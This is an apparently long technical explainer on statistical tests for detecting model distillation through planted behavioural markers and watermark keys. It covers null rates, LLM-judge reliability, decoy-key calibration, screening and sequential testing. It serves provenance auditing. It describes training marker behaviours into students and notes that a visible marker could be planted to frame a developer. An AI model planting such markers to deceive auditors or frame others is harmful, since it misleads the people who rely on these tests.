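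The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the excess. With 10,000 prompts and a null rate of 1.67 percent, a suspect that showed the marker in 2.5 percent of replies would have a z-score of 6.5, but a slight difference in style could easily cause a gap that small. The auditor should therefore also report a range for the suspect's true rate.

The usual textbook interval is the observed rate p̂ = k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly near 0 and 100 percent, where marker rates often lie. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the interval's width shrinks to zero when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, as if no uncertainty remained. The interval can also extend below 0 or above 100 percent. One of Yang and colleagues' unmarked OLMo students showed the marker in 3 of 561 replies, and the textbook interval for its rate would start below zero.

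The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every rate that a two-sided z-test would not reject given the observed count, a construction that NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes as inverting the test. With c = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are:

(p̂ + c²/2n ± c √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n)

For 90 marked replies in 561, the Wilson interval is 13.2 to 19.3 percent, far above the null rate. The three Gemma students trained on unmarked answers never showed the marker in 1,683 replies, so the interval for their true rate is 0 to 0.23 percent.

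### How reliable is the counting?

The simplest scorer is a fixed text pattern, such as the final question mark that Yang and colleagues counted in their pilot study. The pattern matched 450 of 452 outputs from the marked student (Wilson interval 98.4 to 99.9 percent) and 23 of 452 from the unmarked one (3.4 to 7.5 percent). Anyone who repeats the count will get the same result. But the pattern also matches any other final question, such as "Shall I continue?", and misses a request phrased as a statement. It can't detect the conditional remark at all.

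For the main study, Yang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a judge. They gave it the prompt and the reply, but not the identity of the student that wrote the reply, and told it to answer "yes", "no" or "abstain", choosing "no" when uncertain. Three people then independently scored 200 of the replies, 100 for each type of marker. Yang and colleagues selected these so that the judge had marked half of each hundred "yes".

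They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here, Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected if both sides kept their overall proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random. For the closing question, the judge and the majority of the three people agreed on 92 of 100 replies. They would agree on 50 by chance, so κ = (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.84. For the conditional remark, they agreed on 89, so κ = 0.78.

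The judge found the conditional remark in only 3.7 percent of the students' replies overall, rather than in half of them. When Yang and colleagues reweighted their sample to that frequency, kappa dropped to 0.40, even though raw agreement rose slightly to about 92 percent. Two scorers who nearly always choose "no" would agree about 86 percent of the time by chance, so the raw agreement is only about 6 percentage points better than chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes the same effect in judging coding agents, where kappa for rare violations was close to zero or negative despite high raw agreement.

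Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to this property of kappa, but the judge also appears to have a real weakness in their data. The human majority overruled 8 percent of its "no" verdicts on the conditional remark. If that share applied to all the replies it rejected, the judge would miss nearly 8 remarks in every 100 replies and correctly find about 3. It would catch less than a third of the remarks that people see, compared with almost three quarters for the closing question. This estimate is rough because it depends on 4 disagreements in 50 replies, but it is a good reason to prefer the closing question when the provider has a choice.

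### Why the null rate needs the same judge, prompts and settings

A judge that misses markers makes the test weaker. A judge that sees markers where there are none can cause false accusations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate θ and the rate that the judge reports:

reported rate = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

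where q₁ is the share of marked replies that the judge recognises and q₀ the share of unmarked replies that it correctly rejects. When the true rate is low, the second term dominates and the judge overstates it. A judge with q₀ = 0.98 would find about 11 marked replies in 561 from a model that never shows the marker. This is harmless if the null rate comes from the same judge, because the same false marks then appear on both sides of the comparison.

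An auditor can wrongly accuse a student if the null rate and the student's count come from different test conditions. In Yang and colleagues' pilot, the unmarked Qwen student ended 5.1 percent of its replies with a question mark, which would be about 29 in 561. Under the main study's null rate of 1.67 percent, that count has a p-value of roughly 1 in 7 million, so the auditor would accuse a student that never saw a marked answer. The pilot and the main study used different scorers, prompts, sampling settings and teachers, and any of these could contribute to the gap between the two rates.

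Sampling settings can even make a marker disappear. Suppose that a student, after finishing its answer, has a 16 percent chance of adding a question and otherwise stops. With ordinary random sampling, the auditor sees the marker in about 16 percent of replies. If the settings always select the most probable continuation, the student always stops and the marker never appears. On a hosted service, the auditor can request particular settings but, as Fang and colleagues note, cannot assume that the operator applies them.

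Length limits matter because the question comes at the end of a reply, where a limit can cut it off. In the pilot, Yang and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, and 525 of the unmarked student's 1,000 replies and 222 of the marked student's did not end in a complete sentence. They kept only the 452 prompts for which both students finished their last sentence. In the main study, they kept the 561 of 1,000 prompts for which every Qwen student finished its last sentence. The discarded prompts were mostly maths and code, and they acknowledge that dropping them probably raised the measured rates. A null rate from the remaining prompts would not be a fair comparison for a suspect tested on long coding tasks.

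The same judge can make errors at different rates on different models' replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Judging the conditional remark may involve a similar problem. Yang and colleagues' judge agreed with people least on Qwen's replies, which they attribute to Qwen's natural prose resembling the marker. If the judge's q₀ were two percentage points lower on the suspect's prose than on the reference models', an innocent suspect would gain about 11 false marks and end up around the threshold of 21. The auditor should therefore have people who don't know which model wrote the replies check a sample of the suspect's.

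### Abstentions

Yang and colleagues let their judge abstain when a reply is too short, cut off or garbled to assess. They leave abstentions out of the denominator, so the rate is yes / (yes + no). Abstentions seem to have been rare in their data. For example, one student's published rate of 1.61 percent matches 9 marked replies in 560 but not 9 in 561.

With an uncooperative suspect, the rule for handling abstentions could decide the verdict. Fifteen marked replies in 561 give a p-value of 0.053, which is too weak to support an accusation. If the judge abstains on 281 replies and finds the same 15 among the remaining 280, the p-value is about 0.0001. Leaving out abstentions is reasonable if they are unrelated to the marker, but a suspect's replies may often run out of space before the point where a closing question would appear. The auditor should fix the rule in advance, apply it to the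 innocent models too, and publish the number of abstentions. A cautious auditor would also repeat the test, counting every abstention on the suspect's replies as "no", and accuse only if the result holds.

### Has anyone tested the procedure on innocent models?

Yang and colleagues did not test the complete procedure on a range of innocent models, so its false-positive rate in practice is unknown. Their published rates allow a partial check. With a threshold of 21 marked replies, none of the nine students trained on the original unmarked answers would be flagged, since they gave between 0 and 12, while all nine trained on closing questions at 20 percent density would be, since they gave between 80 and 192. The gap is large, but three of the nine innocent students were also used to set the null rate, and none of the nine was a commercial assistant.

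Other audits have done more to check for false alarms. Fang and colleagues ran their audit on honest endpoints and had no false alarms in 16 trials, then none in 28 later ones, 13 of them on newly released models. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), which traces models trained on a marked model's judgments, reports no false alarms on 40 models from families not used in calibration. Chang and colleagues checked 100 watermark keys against 65 held-out combinations of innocent model and sampling temperature. A comparable trial for the closing question would need many independently developed assistants, all answering the same prompts and scored by the same judge.

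## How do we know how often an innocent model shows the marker?

Finding 90 closing questions in 561 replies is overwhelming evidence of distillation if 1.67 percent of innocent models' replies end with such a question, but unremarkable if 15 percent do. The table applies the binomial test to this count at four null rates.

| Null rate | Expected marked replies | z-score | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
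| 1.67% | 9.4 | 26.6 | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| 5% | 28.1 | 12.0 | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| 10% | 56.1 | 4.8 | 0.000006 |
| 15% | 84.2 | 0.7 | 0.26 |

An auditor who accuses only at p-values of 0.001 or less would have to drop the case once the null rate reached about 11.6 percent.

The 1.67 percent figure comes from Yang and colleagues' small base models, so it is a poor guide to the rate for commercial assistants, which an auditor would most want to test.

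### What current assistants do

Most chatbots end many of their answers with an offer. Search Engine Land's *LLM nudges*, a trade-press comparison, lists the typical wording as "Would you like me…" for Gemini, "If you want…" for ChatGPT, "If you tell me…" for Microsoft Copilot and "Let me know…" for Meta AI. A rule that counts final question marks would catch Gemini's offers but miss most of the others.

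Yang and colleagues' judge would probably reject many of Gemini's offers too, because offering to draw up an itinerary isn't a question about the user's purpose or situation. Such a narrow definition keeps the null rate low.

It may not bring the rate close to zero, though. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in public collections of conversations. In one of them, WildChat, two of the largest categories were requests for context and questions that just keep the conversation going. Requests for context resemble the planted marker, although many of them presumably come before an answer rather than after it.

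The rate also differs between developers. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) counted how often AI agents stopped to ask the user something during long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23 percent of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

The null rate also changes over time. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (March 2026) reported that ChatGPT had stopped ending its replies with follow-up questions. A null rate measured on the older version would be out of date.

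The system prompt may affect the null rate as much as the model does. The forum post *engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* tested Gemini 3, GPT-5 and several Claude models without a system prompt and found no engagement bait in any reply, though it counted ordinary offers of further help separately. It concluded that a system prompt had probably caused the habit. If so, the same model could have one null rate in its consumer app and another through its API.

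The rate also depends on the topic. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that OLMo-2-32b invited users to continue the conversation in 14 percent of its replies. Estimates ranged from about 5 to 20 percent depending on the risk the prompt described, with wide margins of error. For one type of prompt, the rate was below 1 percent by the seventh turn.

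Each study counted something different, so none of these figures can serve as the null rate for the closing question. They also vary so much that an auditor can't safely use a rate measured on another model, in another year or with other prompts.

### Innocent models do not share one rate

The binomial test assumes that every innocent model shows the marker at the same rate, p₀. If the rates differ, testing against their average can make an innocent model look distilled. Suppose innocent assistants ask closing questions in 8 percent of replies on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between assistants. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, about one innocent assistant in 13 has a true rate of 16 percent or more. Yet 90 marked replies in 561 (16 percent) give a z-score of 7.0 against a null rate of 8 percent.

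Using more prompts doesn't help. Ten times as many would raise the z-score to 22, but one innocent assistant in 13 would still show the marker that often. The auditor needs to test more innocent models to find out how widely their rates vary.

The simplest way to use such models is to rank the suspect among them. If M innocent models answer the same prompts, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of innocent models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1)

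This calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it needs many models. Yang and colleagues trained nine students on answers with closing questions at 20 percent density and nine on unmarked answers. Every student in the first group outscored every student in the second, but the p-value for each would still be 1/10, the lowest possible with nine comparison models.

### Calibrating on reference models

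*Radioactive Feedback* applies this ranking with 100 reference models per setting. It studies label-only distillation, an unusual kind in which the student never sees the teacher's text. The student writes 16 answers to each prompt, the teacher scores each one from 0 to 100, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The marker therefore has to reach the student through the scores.

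The provider first picks features on which equally good answers can differ, such as single or double quotation marks in code, or "Therefore" or "So" in the conclusion of a maths solution. For each feature, it registers a preferred side, written as a sign c of +1 or −1. The teacher then returns

r = r₀ + 5cφ

where r₀ is the ordinary score and φ is +1 or −1 depending on which side the answer shows. Answers with an ordinary score below 60 get no adjustment, and the result always stays between 0 and 100. The adjustment cannot reverse the order of two answers whose ordinary scores differ by more than 10 points, so it mainly affects choices between answers of similar quality.

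Students picked up the preferences. When the researchers marked one feature at a time, a Llama student chose the preferred side up to 64.9 percentage points more often than a student trained on ordinary scores. With four features marked at once, the average increase was between 7.6 and 15.4 points across nine pairings of student and teacher. If anything, the students performed slightly better on the tasks. However, training designed to reverse the preferences cut the largest four-feature increase from 15.4 to 1.8 points.

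The researchers ran the audit in two settings. In one, a Llama-3-8B student learned from a Qwen teacher, and the four features were matters of form such as quotation marks. In the other, a Qwen3-30B-A3B student learned from GPT-6 Astra, and the features were solution strategies, such as whether to use coordinates in a geometry problem. The auditor sends up to 500 prompts per feature and calculates

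T = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢcᵢφᵢ

Here, n is the number of prompts, qᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not, and cᵢ is the registered sign for the feature that prompt i tests. φᵢ is 0 when the answer doesn't clearly show either side. A model with no preferences would score about zero, but zero is not a safe baseline because an innocent model may happen to prefer double quotation marks.

For each setting, the researchers therefore trained 100 reference models from the same starting model as the student, with the same data and training budget. Fifty were clean references, which learned from ordinary scores. The other fifty were sham references, which learned from scores with an equally strong bias towards unrelated features. If biased scoring in general shifts the registered features, the shift will appear in the shams, so the reference scores will already include it.

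All eight marked students, four in each setting, scored higher than all 100 of their references. Each therefore has a p-value of 1/101, just under 1 percent, which is the lowest possible with 100 references. With T multiplied by 100, the weakest marked student scored 6.60 in both settings, while the highest reference scored 1.15 in the Llama setting and 1.50 in the Qwen setting.

The audit flagged none of the 40 unmarked models from other families. They scored at most 1.00 in the Llama setting and 1.10 in the Qwen setting.

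The p-value is valid only if an innocent suspect is exchangeable with the references, meaning that it is equally likely to land at any rank among them. This assumption is reasonable in the laboratory, where the researchers trained all the models in the same way. An auditor testing a commercial model rarely knows its starting model, data and training method, so they cannot build a matching pool of references.

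Testing the 40 outside models only partly addresses this concern. Twenty were trained from one Qwen model and 20 from one Llama model, all with the same data and method as the references. The threshold held for these two other starting models, though one outside model in the Llama setting came within 0.15 points of it. We can infer little from this about assistants that other companies built with different data and methods.

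Low p-values also require a lot of computation. A p-value of 0.001 takes 999 references. In the Llama setting, the teacher had to score about 20 million answers for a pool of 100 references, so it would have to score about 200 million for 999.

An auditor looking for closing questions could use existing assistants instead of training new ones, but would struggle to find 999 that different developers built independently. Some may themselves have been distilled from the teacher. If one such model in a pool of 100 outscores the suspect, the p-value rises from 1/101 to 2/101 and exceeds a 1 percent threshold. The auditor should at least leave out models from the laboratories that providers have accused of distillation.

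### Calibrating on decoy keys

With a secret watermark key, the auditor can avoid the shortage of innocent models by comparing keys instead. A decoy key is a random key that the provider never used on the answers it sold. Chang and colleagues have the teacher write sample answers under the real key k* and under each of M decoys, then calculate a score S(k) for how closely the suspect's text matches the samples for key k. The p-value is again a rank:

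p = (1 + number of decoys with S(k) ≥ S(k*)) / (M + 1)

If 4 of 999 decoys match the suspect at least as well as the real key does, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

This p-value is exact. The provider drew the real key at random, the auditor draws the decoys from the same generator, and the scoring method treats all the keys alike. If the suspect is innocent, the real key had no influence on its text, so the real key is equally likely to hold any of the M + 1 ranks. The chance that it lands in the top m is therefore m/(M + 1).

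The argument holds whatever the suspect's architecture, training data or style. An innocent model that writes strangely may match some keys better than others, but before the draw, the real key was no more likely than any decoy to be one of those keys.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real key. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of decoys can justify. A tie between a decoy and the real key raises the p-value, so ties favour the suspect. With M decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so an auditor needs at least 99 decoys to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001.

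Decoys take much less computation than reference models. Chang and colleagues needed about 27 minutes on one graphics processor for each key, or roughly 450 hours for 1,000 keys, and they can reuse the results for every suspect they test against the same teacher.

### The guarantee averages over keys

The decoy test's stated false-positive rate is an average over random draws of the key. But a provider draws its key once and may then use it to test many suspect models, so the provider needs to know the rate for that particular key.

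The false-positive rate for a single key can be very different from the average over all keys. Chang and colleagues' detector removes the patterns that ordinary models share before it compares keys. When they left those patterns in and tested innocent models at a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent, the typical key flagged none of them, but a key at the 95th percentile flagged 38 to 44 percent. The average over all 1,000 keys must still be 5 percent, because exactly 50 of them rank in the top 50 for any suspect.

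With the common patterns removed, the keys behaved much more alike. Chang and colleagues tested 1,000 keys on 129 clean cases (43 innocent models at three sampling temperatures each). At a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent, the median key flagged 4.3 percent of cases and the key at the 90th percentile flagged 9.9 percent. The worst key flagged between 23.4 and 26.2 percent, depending on the watermark setting.

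Some of this spread is due to chance. Chang and colleagues calculate that even if all 1,000 keys were perfectly calibrated, the worst could plausibly reach 13.5 percent. That benchmark may be too low, because it seems to treat the 129 cases as independent. If each model always got the same result at all three temperatures, there would be only 43 independent cases, and the worst key could reach about 21 percent by chance alone. It is therefore uncertain how far the worst key exceeds what chance would produce, but a provider cannot assume that its key is typical.

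A provider can check its key on a wide range of innocent models before using it, and replace it if it flags too many. The auditor should then apply the same check to the decoy keys. Otherwise the real key and the decoys are selected differently, and the p-value is no longer exact.

### Could a random behavioural marker earn the same guarantee?

The closing question has no key, and the provider chooses it deliberately instead of drawing it at random.

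In principle, a provider could avoid this problem by choosing its marker at random from a long list of habits. It would publish a hash of the list, then use the result of a later public lottery to pick the entry. The list would stay secret, and nobody could suspect the provider of picking a habit that its rivals were about to adopt. The auditor would later measure every habit on the list in the suspect's replies and see where the chosen one ranks.

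If the suspect is innocent, the lottery didn't influence it, so the chosen habit is equally likely to hold any rank. The p-value is exact for the same reason as with keys, even if some habits are naturally far more common than others. It would be better to rank the habits by how far each exceeds its usual rate in reference models than by raw rate, because common habits would usually have higher raw rates than a rare planted one. Estimating the usual rates badly reduces the test's power but doesn't increase its average false-positive rate, as long as the auditor estimates them in the same way for every habit.

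The main obstacle is that a p-value of 0.001 requires a list of 1,000 habits that customers will accept and auditors can count. Combining ten two-way choices, such as whether to number or bullet items, is more practical. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes, and an auditor can score all the codes on the same replies.

The code in *Radioactive Feedback* is built this way, but it has only four signs, and the researchers chose them instead of drawing them at random. Even with a random draw, the p-value could not fall below 1/16 because there are only 16 possible codes, so the test would still need reference models.

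A randomly chosen habit would also have the same weakness as a random key, because its guarantee holds only on average over the draws. If the draw picked the habit of closing with a question, and most new assistants then happened to adopt it, the test would wrongly flag many innocent models.

### How the marker can reach an innocent developer's model

Calibration accounts for markers that appear by chance or because of a model's natural habits, but it doesn't help when the marker came from the teacher by a route the suspect's developer didn't know about.

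One way an innocent model could pick up the marker is by training on watermarked text from the public web. Crawlers probably collect too little text with any one token-level watermark to produce a positive result. Chang and colleagues' detector did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the fine-tuning examples carried the watermark, and a crawl is likely to contain a far smaller share from any one teacher.

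A marker that is a visible habit could cause more trouble, because web text influences many models at once. If closing questions become more common online, the null rate may rise for every new assistant, and reference models from before the marker's release would understate it. The reference models should therefore be about as recent as the suspect.

A model can also pick up the marker from another student. Suppose a company distils the teacher and releases the student's weights, and an unrelated developer trains a third model on that student's answers. If the third model asked closing questions at 90 percent of the rate of Yang and colleagues' Qwen students at 20 percent density, it would do so in about 80 of 561 replies, far above the threshold of 21 for a null rate of 1.67 percent.

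Strictly speaking, the third model was not distilled from the teacher, because its training data included the student's answers and none of the teacher's. Accusing it would be a false positive that neither clean reference models nor decoy keys could prevent. If enough of the watermark survives two rounds of training, a student of a student could also be an exception to Chang and colleagues' argument that only training on the keyed text can pass on information about the key. When a developer admits to using another model's outputs, the auditor should test that other model too.

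Anyone who knows what a visible marker looks like can train it into a model to frame the developer or discredit the test.

### Screening many models

A low false-positive rate gives less protection when the auditor tests many models and few of them are guilty. Let π be the share of tested models that are students of the teacher, P the power and α the false-positive rate. The share of accusations that are correct is

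πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models from a public repository, 10 of which were distilled from the teacher. For each of three false-positive rates, the table uses the power that Chang and colleagues achieved in their hardest main setting.

| False-positive rate | Power | Students detected | Innocent models accused | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
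| 1% | 65% | 6.5 | 9.9 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 82% |

At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, about six in seven accusations would be wrong. At 0.1 percent, most would be right, but the auditor would miss more than half of the students.

Evidence from outside the test greatly affects the probability that a model with a positive result is a student. If account records already suggest that a suspect is as likely to be a student as not, π is 50 percent. A positive result at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a power of 65 percent then raises the probability to 98.5 percent. For a model picked at random from the repository, the probability after the same result would be 40 percent.

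To keep the chance of accusing even one innocent model among 1,000 to at most 5 percent, an auditor can divide 5 percent by 1,000 and accuse a model only if its p-value is 0.00005 or less. Reaching a p-value that low takes 19,999 decoys, or about 9,000 hours of processor time at Chang and colleagues' rate. Assembling a comparable pool of reference models is not feasible.

The averages in the table also don't show the risk of choosing a key that flags far more innocent models than average. If the nominal false positive rate is 5 percent but the key actually flags a quarter of innocent models, this screening would wrongly flag about 250 models instead of 50. Repeating the test with new prompts would not help much, because the same accidental resemblance between the key and the models' writing would probably reappear.

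Retesting the flagged models with a second key, drawn independently and used on the teacher in a different period, would be more effective. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent for each key, the expected number of innocent models accused drops from 9.9 to about 0.1. But the second test would usually miss a student that trained on answers from only one of the two periods.

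## How many queries does the test need?

The number of queries the test needs depends on four numbers: the null rate p₀ at which innocent models show the marker, the rate p₁ at which a student shows it, the false-positive rate α and the power. The auditor chooses α and the power but has to estimate p₀ and p₁, and the gap between those two rates has the largest effect on the number of queries. For example, Yang and colleagues' Qwen students showed the marker 16 percent of the time. A sample of 561 replies is far more than an auditor needs to distinguish such a student from innocent models if their rate is 1.67 percent, but far too small if their rate is 15 percent.

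### The sample-size formula

In n replies, an innocent model produces np₀ marked replies on average, with a standard deviation of √(np₀(1 − p₀)). The same expressions with p₁ describe a student. If n is large, both counts roughly follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the threshold c for an accusation has to satisfy two conditions:

c = np₀ + z_α √(np₀(1 − p₀))

c = np₁ − z_β √(np₁(1 − p₁))

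The first condition puts c high enough that only a share α of innocent models reach it. The second puts it low enough that all but a share β of students reach it, where β is 1 minus the power. The values z_α and z_β are the distances, in standard deviations, that cut off those shares of a bell curve. They are 3.09 for a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and 1.645 for a power of 95 percent. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

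n ≈ [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a student rate of 16 percent and a null rate of 1.67 percent, the numerator is 3.09 × 0.128 + 1.645 × 0.367, or about 1.00. Dividing by the 0.1433 gap between the two rates gives 6.97, and squaring gives 48.6, so by the formula the test needs 49 replies.

Forty-nine replies are too few, because the bell curve fits badly when an innocent model is expected to produce fewer than one marked reply. By the exact binomial calculation, an innocent model produces five or more marked replies in 49 about 0.13 percent of the time, so the auditor has to require six, which catches only 82 percent of students. The smallest sample that meets both targets is 63 replies, with the same threshold of six. An innocent model reaches that threshold 0.065 percent of the time and a student 95.1 percent of the time.

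Adding a few replies can lower the test's power. At 69 replies, six marked ones are no longer rare enough to satisfy the 0.1 percent limit, so the threshold rises to seven and power drops to 94 percent. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, avoid this by choosing the smallest number of replies at which power is above the target and stays above it for every larger number. Their rule gives 71 replies here. It is safer when the auditor can't predict how many replies the judge will be able to score.

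The table gives the number of queries needed for several pairs of rates, all at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a power of 95 percent. The exact figures are the smallest sample sizes that meet both requirements.

| Null rate | Student rate | Formula | Exact test | Marked replies required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67% | 41% | 10 | 17 | 4 |
| 1.67% | 16% | 49 | 63 | 6 |
| 2.5% | 16% | 65 | 79 | 8 |
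| 5% | 16% | 135 | 155 | 18 |
| 1.8% | 7.4% | 226 | 259 | 13 |
| 10% | 16% | 651 | 682 | 94 |
| 15% | 16% | 29,120 | about 29,300 | about 4,590 |

The 41 percent rate is for the Qwen students whose teacher asked a question in every answer, and the 1.8 and 7.4 percent rates are for the conditional remark. The null rate of 2.5 percent is the upper confidence bound on the measured 1.67 percent. Allowing for that uncertainty adds only 16 replies to the number needed.

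A stricter false-positive rate also adds few queries. Screening 1,000 models took a threshold of 0.005 percent, which is 20 times stricter than 0.1 percent, but this raises the exact number of queries needed for the 16 percent student only from 63 to 87. A smaller gap between the rates adds many more queries because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A chattier generation of innocent assistants would therefore hurt the test more than a court that demanded a stricter false-positive rate.

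### When only part of the training data was marked

A distiller may mix the teacher's answers with other text. Let f be the share of the training answers that came from the marked teacher. The simplest assumption is that the student's excess over the null rate shrinks in proportion:

p₁ = p₀ + f(p_full − p₀)

where p_full is the rate of a student trained on the teacher's answers alone. With p₀ at 1.67 percent and p_full at 16 percent, the budgets are as follows.

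| Share from the marked teacher | Expected student rate | Formula | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.0% | 49 | 63 |
| 50% | 8.8% | 146 | 175 |
| 25% | 5.3% | 454 | 527 |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2,260 | about 2,430 |

At first, each halving of the share roughly triples the number of queries needed. When the share is very small, the student's rate is close to the null rate, and each halving quadruples the number of queries.

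The experiment by Yang and colleagues can be used to check the assumption that a student's marker rate is proportional to the share of marked answers in its training set. In their 20 percent setting, that share was 19.3 percent. Scaling down each family's rate from the setting with a question in every answer predicts that the marker will appear in 15.6 percent of replies for Gemma, 14.8 percent for OLMo and 9.3 percent for Qwen. The actual rates were 15.5, 32.0 and 16.0 percent, so the prediction was close for Gemma but too low for the other two. For Qwen, an auditor who relied on the predicted rate would have used the formula to plan for 132 replies when 49 would be enough.

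This check covers only dilution with answers from the same teacher with the marker off. A real distiller might add answers from an assistant that ends its answers differently, or train on them last, and either could suppress the marker more than proportionally. Results with token-level watermarks give some reason for caution. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Chang and colleagues detected more than 90 percent of students once three quarters of the training traces carried the watermark, but their detector did no better than chance when only a tenth did. They did not vary the number of prompts at such low shares, so it is unclear whether more prompts would have helped.

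### Why a near-zero null rate saves so many queries

Zhang and colleagues work out the mathematics of dilution for a related problem. Their audit, IRIS, tests whether a commercial gateway (a service that resells access to many models) serves the model it advertises. A dishonest gateway might send a fraction ε of requests to a cheaper substitute. IRIS prompts the gateway for random digits or coin flips, which language models produce badly, each in its own way. It then counts the "tells", which are replies untypical of the advertised model.

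If the honest model produces tells at rate a and the substitute at rate q, the gateway produces them at rate (1 − ε)a + εq. This is the same formula as for diluted training data, with a as the null rate. The formula follows for a gateway because each reply comes from one model or the other, but for a student it is only an assumption about how training works.

The cost of the IRIS audit depends on whether honest models ever produce tells. If they almost never do, a single tell is enough for an accusation, and the number of queries needed to see one with probability 1 − δ is

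m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

The query budget then grows as 1/ε, so halving the fraction ε only doubles the number of queries. If honest models produce tells at some fixed rate, the auditor must detect a small excess over that rate, and the budget grows as 1/ε².

This is a strong reason to choose a distillation marker that innocent models almost never produce. Suppose 10 percent of a student's training answers are marked, and training only on marked answers would make the marker appear in 16 percent of its replies. If innocent models produce the marker in 1.67 percent of replies (the null rate), the audit needs about 2,430 replies. If the null rate is practically zero, 188 replies have a 95 percent chance of including at least one marked answer. Innocent models almost never produce the pairing planted in reasoning traces, which helps explain why 5 to 20 queries were enough to detect it.

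However, this saving requires the auditor to collect many innocent replies. If one marked reply in m is enough to accuse, the auditor must show that the null rate is at most about α/m. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 1,000 innocent replies, none of them marked, justify a budget of only 16 queries at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. With 3,000 innocent replies the limit is 50 queries, and with 10,000 it is 166. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, an auditor who wanted to accuse on a single mark in 19 replies would need about 57,000 innocent replies without one.

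### Stopping early

A fixed budget wastes queries when the answer is obvious after 20 replies. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, instead updates a running total after every reply. For the first case in the table above with a 16 percent student, a marked reply adds

ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(0.16/0.0167) = 2.26

and an unmarked reply adds

ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.84/0.9833) = −0.158

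The total measures how much better the replies fit a student than an innocent model. The auditor accuses when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.95/0.001) = 6.86, and ends the test without an accusation when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.99. Otherwise the auditor sends another prompt.

An accusation takes at least four marked replies, and four are enough only if they come within the first 17. If the first 20 replies are all unmarked, the test ends in the suspect's favour. A student with a 16 percent chance of marking each reply has about a 3 percent chance of being cleared this way. That accounts for most of the 5 percent of such students that the test may miss.

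Wald's formula for the average length divides the expected final total by the average change per reply. For a student, this is

[0.95 × 6.86 + 0.05 × (−2.99)] / [0.16 × 2.26 − 0.84 × 0.158] ≈ 28

For an innocent model, the same calculation gives about 25. The true averages are slightly higher, because the total usually jumps past the upper limit instead of landing on it. Even so, the test typically needs about half of the 63 replies in the fixed design. The reduction is similar in the harder case of 16 against 10 percent. There the averages are about 370 for a student and 200 for an innocent model, compared with 682 in the fixed design.

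Sequential tests can miss a student whose rate is lower than planned. When the true rate is below about 6.5 percent, the total falls on average, so the test will usually clear a student that shows the marker 5 percent of the time. A fixed sample of 561 replies would catch most such students. An auditor who suspects heavy dilution should therefore set p₁ low before starting, although this makes the test longer.

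The auditor also has to fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose the auditor instead calculates the ordinary binomial p-value after every reply and accuses the first time it is 0.001 or less. Two marked replies among the first three are enough for an accusation, as are three among the first 12 or four among the first 26. Each of these results is rare for an innocent model, but checking after every reply gives the model many chances to produce one. By the 26th reply, the false-positive rate is already about 0.23 percent, more than twice the nominal 0.1 percent, and it keeps rising with further replies.

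An auditor can do this without meaning to cheat. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read stock charts, notes that researchers routinely stop API evaluations early because money runs out, a provider withdraws the model, or interim results look clear. A fixed-sample test is not valid if the data influenced when sampling stopped.

An auditor who treats the audit as a series of bets can stop at any time. The auditor starts with one imaginary unit of money. In the example, each marked reply multiplies the total by 0.16/0.0167, or 9.6, and each unmarked reply multiplies it by 0.84/0.9833, or 0.85. If the suspect is innocent and its rate of marked replies is at most 1.67 percent, the auditor can't expect to gain from these bets, and the probability of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000. The auditor can therefore accuse the suspect whenever the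 total reaches 1,000 units, or give up at any point. A poor guess at p₁ makes the bets less profitable but doesn't raise the false-positive rate. Statisticians call the running total an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same family of methods to let auditors also choose later tests based on earlier results.

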